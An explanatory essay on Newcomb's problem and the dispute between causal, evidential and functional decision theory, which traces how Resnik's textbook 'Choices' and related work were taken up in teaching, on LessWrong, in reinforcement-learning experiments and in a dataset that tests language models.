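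Lewis, in "Why Ain'cha Rich?", calls the dispute a standoff. People who take one box ask why those who take both aren't rich, if they are so rational. Those who take both answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that they knew this all along. People who take one box can't imagine being in that position themselves. If the predictor left the million only for people it expected to take both boxes, taking both would be the better news, so evidential decision theorists would take both. On their conception of rationality, nobody can expect in advance that the irrational choice will pay more. The wealth of people who take one box is therefore a good argument only to someone who already shares that conception.

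Causal decision theorists can concede part of the point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should first become someone who takes one box, because the predictor would then leave the million. Taking one box would still be irrational when the time came. This view is consistent, but it implies that someone who has prepared perfectly will then act irrationally.

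In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick proposed weighing both kinds of expected utility. Leaving aside a further term for what an act symbolizes, the value of an act is

w × (causal expected utility) + (1 − w) × (evidential expected utility)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the agent gives to causal reasoning. Nozick observed that people change their choice when the sums change. Hardly anyone would risk the million for a single dollar, and hardly anyone would leave the red box behind if it held nearly as much as the blue one might.

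In Resnik's version, with x dollars in the red box, causal expected utility favors taking both by x, and evidential expected utility favors taking one by $800,000 − x. The weighted total favors taking both when

x > (1 − w) × $800,000

With equal weights, you should take both boxes only if the red box holds more than $400,000. With Resnik's $1,000, you should take one unless w, the weight on the causal theory, is above 0.99875, so even a small weight on the evidential theory is enough to favor taking one. A pure evidential decision theorist would also switch to taking both boxes once the red box held more than $800,000, so people's switching doesn't show that they weigh both theories. The formula also can't be applied until the agent has chosen a weight, and the two sides will disagree about which weight to choose.

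Philosophers are still divided over Newcomb's problem. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,071 of them answered the question about Newcomb's problem, while the rest skipped it or didn't know the problem well enough. Of those who answered, 39.03% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned toward one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. Doubts about whether causes exist can't explain many of the votes for one box, since only 4.15% of the 892 philosophers who answered a separate question on causation leaned toward the view that it doesn't exist.

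Decision theorists are less evenly split. Of the 48 who answered, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. They know the arguments best, but people who find causal decision theory convincing may also be more likely to go into the field.

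## The textbook's use in teaching and in decision theory for AI

Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between dominance and expected utility 18 years before Resnik did, so a later author who presents it this way may not have read *Choices*. A citation, a quotation or a reading list is better evidence that someone used the book, though even a citation may concern another topic. For example, one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* compares the encyclopedia's way of measuring utility to the one on pages 88 to 91 of *Choices*, well before the Predictor paradox.

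### Courses and other textbooks

*Philosophy 4300* (Velasco 2019), the web page for a one-semester course on decision theory, lists *Choices* as the only required book. The tentative schedule planned four weeks on probability, two on utility and three on game theory. The class was to finish Resnik's chapter 4 in the second week on utility, so Newcomb's problem would have shared that week with other paradoxes. A single course can't show how widely teachers use the book.

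Velasco's optional reading for the same week was *Decision Theory*, a draft chapter by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, who introduces the problem differently. Titelbaum starts with Leonard Savage, who weighted outcomes by the unconditional probabilities of the states, so that his theory always agrees with dominance. He then introduces Jeffrey's conditional probabilities with Jeffrey's own example of a dinner guest choosing a wine. The guest is 75% confident that his host will cook to suit the bottle, serving chicken with white and beef with red. White wine is worth 1 with chicken and −1 with beef, while red is worth 0 with chicken and 1 with beef. The expected utility is therefore 0.5 for white and 0.75 for red. Nobody objects to conditional probabilities here, because the wine actually influences the meal.

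Titelbaum's readers have already adopted Jeffrey's theory when Newcomb's problem appears, and the problem is a difficulty for that theory alone. Titelbaum traces the difficulty to Jeffrey's formula, which measures how good the news of an event would be. A sports fan could use it to evaluate the news that an injured player will play tonight, even though the fan has no say in whether he plays. The formula doesn't distinguish between that event and the fan's own acts.

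Titelbaum then gives another example, in which he is at a bar deciding whether to order a third appletini. People with addictive personalities are more likely both to order one and to become smokers. The drink is worth 1 to him and becoming a smoker −100, so ordering is better by 1 whether or not he ends up smoking. By Jeffrey's formula, he should still refuse the drink if ordering it raises his probability of becoming a smoker by more than one percentage point. Titelbaum thinks this is clearly wrong, since the drink won't change his personality.

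Resnik's students have to ask whether decision theory contradicts itself, while Titelbaum's learn that one theory goes wrong and that causal decision theory was the response. Titelbaum's approach makes it easier to see why a new theory was needed. But it starts from the bar example, where most people already side with the causal theorists, and someone who would take only the blue box may not accept that example as a fair substitute for Newcomb's problem.

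Martin Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* (2009) has a separate chapter on causal and evidential decision theory, after its chapters on utility and probability. Resnik treated the dispute between the two theories as the last of several puzzles about utility.

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) resembles Resnik's chapter even more closely but shows no sign of drawing on it. Schmidtz and Wright give their predictor a 90% record and arrive at $900,000 and $101,000, exactly Resnik's totals. They never mention Resnik, and they explain that they put a number on the "enormous confidence" in Nozick's story so they could calculate with it. Anyone who keeps Nozick's sums of money and picks 90% will get the same totals.

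Schmidtz and Wright also conclude that people disagree about the boxes because they aren't sure how the causes work. If the closed box sits over a trapdoor at the far end of an auditorium, and the predictor is also a stage magician, a contestant has reason to doubt that the contents are already settled. Suppose that taking one box is worth $799,000 more if her choice influences the contents, and $1,000 less if it doesn't. She should take one box if the probability of influence is above 0.125%, or one in 800. A causal decision theorist can accept this, because a trapdoor is an ordinary cause. Uncertainty about influence may well explain why some people take one box, but it doesn't resolve the puzzle that Nozick and Resnik posed, in which the agent knows she has no influence.

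### The LessWrong FAQ

The clearest link between *Choices* and people who work on AI is the *Decision Theory FAQ*, which Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author using the name crazy88 posted in February 2013 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. They say it draws heavily on two textbooks, Resnik's and Peterson's. Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI's 2014 research guide links to the FAQ.

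Muehlhauser and his co-author credit Resnik for their version of Ellsberg's puzzle. An urn holds 30 yellow balls and 60 that are red or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on yellow than on red, but would also rather bet on "red or blue" than on "yellow or blue". The first preference makes sense only if the probability of red is below one third, and the second only if it is above one third. They also refer readers to Resnik for Savage's reply that people's intuitions are mistaken.

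They also quote the prisoner's dilemma from pages 147 and 148. They cite Douglas Hofstadter in favor of keeping quiet. He argued that "superrational" players would cooperate because each would expect the others to reason the same way.

They list four general sources for Newcomb's problem itself, and Resnik is not among them. Their story follows a 2010 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. The predictor is Omega, a superintelligent machine from another galaxy that has played a thousand games without a mistake. They give the dominance argument before the expected-utility argument, as Resnik did, but they also quote Nozick, so the order isn't evidence of where they got it.

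They then treat the two theories as algorithms, procedures that an agent could run on any problem. With a perfect predictor, the evidential algorithm values one box at $1,000,000 and both at $1,000. Their calculation for the causal algorithm is the same as Resnik's table 4-8, but with an arbitrary 0.5 in place of p.

An algorithm can be tested on other problems, and much of the discussion consists of cases in which one algorithm or the other seems to lose. Yudkowsky's chewing-gum problem is a stronger version of Resnik's smoking case. People with a certain gene tend to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but the gum itself protects them:

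| | Deaths among people with the gene | Deaths among people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% | 8% |
| Don't chew | 99% | 11% |

If 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene, about 85% of chewers and 15% of non-chewers die. An evidential decision theorist who knows nothing more about herself would avoid the gum, even though chewing it would improve her chances of survival whether or not she has the gene.

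Newcomb's soda, also Yudkowsky's, is harder to dismiss. Experimenters randomly assign people to drink one of two sodas. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will get $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will get $1,000. Of earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda. By evidential reasoning, choosing chocolate ice cream is worth $900,000 and choosing vanilla is worth $101,000. These are the totals in Resnik's table 4-7, yet Muehlhauser and his co-author think choosing chocolate is a mistake. Anyone who takes only the blue box because $900,000 is more than $101,000 must either choose chocolate too or give some further reason.

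Causal decision theory has its own awkward cases. In Andy Egan's example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and is fairly sure he isn't one, but he believes that only a psychopath would press the button. If he relies on his present confidence that he isn't a psychopath, a causal calculation favors pressing, but many people think he shouldn't. Philosophers disagree about whether the case counts against the theory, because some causal theorists have proposed other ways to decide when the best act depends on what the agent expects to do.

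In a third group of cases, agents who follow either theory are supposed to lose. Derek Parfit imagined being stranded in a desert and promising a driver a reward for taking him home. The driver can tell whether he means it. Once he is home, paying would neither cause his rescue nor be evidence of it, so on either theory he would refuse. The driver therefore leaves him behind. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Omega supplies the million only to people who would leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million. An agent who follows either theory would take both boxes, and so will almost certainly find only $1,000. Causal decision theorists don't accept that this is losing, since the boxes held only $1,000 and the agent took all of it.

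Muehlhauser drew on Resnik but preferred Peterson. In 2011 he started *The Best Textbooks on Every Subject*, a collection of readers' recommendations on LessWrong. It credits lukeprog, Muehlhauser's username, with recommending Peterson's book over Resnik's as clearer and more up to date. He also complained that both books leave out work on decision theory in computer science and Bayesian statistics.

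### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky wanted a theory whose followers would take one box and still chew the gum. In 2010 he proposed timeless decision theory, which led to *Functional Decision Theory*, a 2017 paper he wrote with Nate Soares. Functional decision theory belongs to a family called *logical decision theories*, which share the rule "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm."

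Two perfect copies of a person, facing the same choice in identical rooms, can't influence each other, but they reason identically, so they will make the same decision. A follower of the rule chooses as if she were deciding for both. If Omega makes its prediction by running a model of her reasoning, the model is like a second copy, and she should take one box because the model will have done the same. Neither the gene in the chewing-gum problem nor the soda is a copy of her reasoning, so in those cases she calculates as a causal decision theorist would. With an even chance of having drunk either soda, she values vanilla at $501,000 and chocolate at $500,000.

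| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Chewing gum | Don't chew | Chew | Chew |
| Newcomb's soda | Chocolate | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| Parfit's desert, once home | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

In Resnik's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares give "affect" a third reading, on which dominance fails when the state depends on the result of the same reasoning that produces the act. They agree that taking the red box won't physically change the blue one, and they don't think correlation alone rules out dominance. Resnik considers only two views, and so leaves out one that many people who take one box might prefer, since it doesn't commit them to giving up harmless pleasures because of a gene.

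The advice now depends on how the predictor works, which Resnik doesn't explain. If it runs a 90% accurate model of your reasoning, the advice is to take one box. If it only looks up how people of your age and education have chosen, it may not be modeling your reasoning, and the same rule could favor taking both. The rule would then recommend different choices for two predictors with identical records. Some cases fall in between, such as a predictor that studies people who reason somewhat as you do, and it is hard to say when another process counts as the same reasoning.

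Long before 2017, causal decision theorists were explaining why two-boxers end up with less money. In a passage from 1999 that Muehlhauser and his co-author quote, James Joyce imagines a conversation between Irene, who took one box and is rich, and Rachel, who took both. Rachel admits that she wishes she were Irene's type, but in this she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Similarly, people who don't chew gum are healthier on average, but nobody infers that they made the better decision.

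Arif Ahmed and Huw Price answered in 2012 that if everyone knows a strategy does better on average, then following it is rational. This can't be quite right in general, because avoiding gum also does better on average. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the comparison with gum by saying that Rachel's reasoning decided what the predictor's model would do, while no reasoning decided her genes. Rachel can reply that the model finished running yesterday. The two sides' real disagreement is over whether she should now think of herself as settling the model's result, and the size of Irene's fortune doesn't help to resolve it.

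### Choosing a character

Resnik discusses a related idea in his chapter on game theory (pages 153 to 156). The philosopher David Gauthier asked which disposition a person should choose if others can read their character. A "straightforward maximizer" does whatever is best for himself on each occasion, while a "constrained maximizer" cooperates with others who are disposed to cooperate.

Resnik's prison terms can illustrate when constraint shortens your sentence. Suppose that your partner will keep quiet if he judges you to be a cooperator and confess if he doesn't, and that he judges correctly with probability q. A disposition to keep quiet then gives you an average sentence of 2q + 25(1 − q) years, and a disposition to confess gives you 10q + (1 − q). Keeping quiet is better if q is above 75%. The arithmetic and the threshold are the same for an evidential decision theorist who expects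 her partner to choose as she does with probability q. But when your partner is judging your disposition, your character influences his choice, so a causal decision theorist can also recommend becoming a cooperator.

The disagreement comes later, in the interrogation room, after the partner has made up his mind. A causal decision theorist would confess at that point if she still could. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Like Gauthier, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend keeping quiet when the partner's choice depends on the same reasoning, but they don't need the agent to have chosen her character earlier. This similarity is not evidence that Resnik's textbook influenced them. Muehlhauser and his co-author took their example, a man whose character others can read, from Parfit.

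### Experiments with artificial agents

Reinforcement learning trains AI agents through rewards. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues describe Newcomb's problem as a conflict between dominance and expected utility, as Resnik did. They cite Nozick for it and do not list Resnik in their references.

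Their agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that have no good grounds for assigning some of the probabilities. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, judges each policy by how it would do under the hypothesis least favorable to it, and picks the policy that does best. A policy can be a mixture, such as taking one box 70% of the time.

For the Newcomb test, Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor forecasts "one box" with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average reward is $10 times that probability, plus $1 whenever it takes both boxes, which comes to

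11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

When the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, the reward rises with the agent's probability of taking one box, so the agent should always take one box. Below 55%, it should always take both. At 90% accuracy, for example, always taking one box earns $9 on average, and always taking both earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each level of accuracy.

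The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it learned none of this from experience. Its caution about unknown probabilities probably made little difference, since nothing important was left uncertain. It succeeded because it compared whole policies and the predictor responded to the policy. But a causal decision theorist who could choose a policy before the predictor read it would choose the same one. The experiment therefore resembles Gauthier's choice of a character more than Resnik's choice between boxes that someone has already filled.

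An agent that learns the value of each act by trial and error can do much worse. If it begins by nearly always taking one box and the predictor is 90% accurate, the opaque box is at first full in almost 90% of rounds. This is equally true of the few rounds in which the agent takes both boxes, because the predictor responds to the agent's policy and not to its act in a particular round. The agent finds that taking both pays $1 more, so it does so more often, and the predictor then fills the opaque box less often. By in effect following the dominance argument, the agent can end up with $2 a round instead of $9. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by James Bell and others that learners of this kind may fail to reach the best policy in such environments.

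Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* in 2024 to test language models, partly because AI agents will often deal with others that reason as they do. Some questions test ability, such as working out what a given theory implies in a given case, and have answers that all decision theorists would accept. Others ask for the model's own view where decision theorists disagree. The researchers found that views varied a good deal between models, but each model's views were fairly consistent across types of question. Models that scored higher on the ability questions also tended to favor evidential decision theory. This correlation doesn't show that better reasoning leads to evidential decision theory, since differences in training could cause both, and the models tested are now at least two years old.
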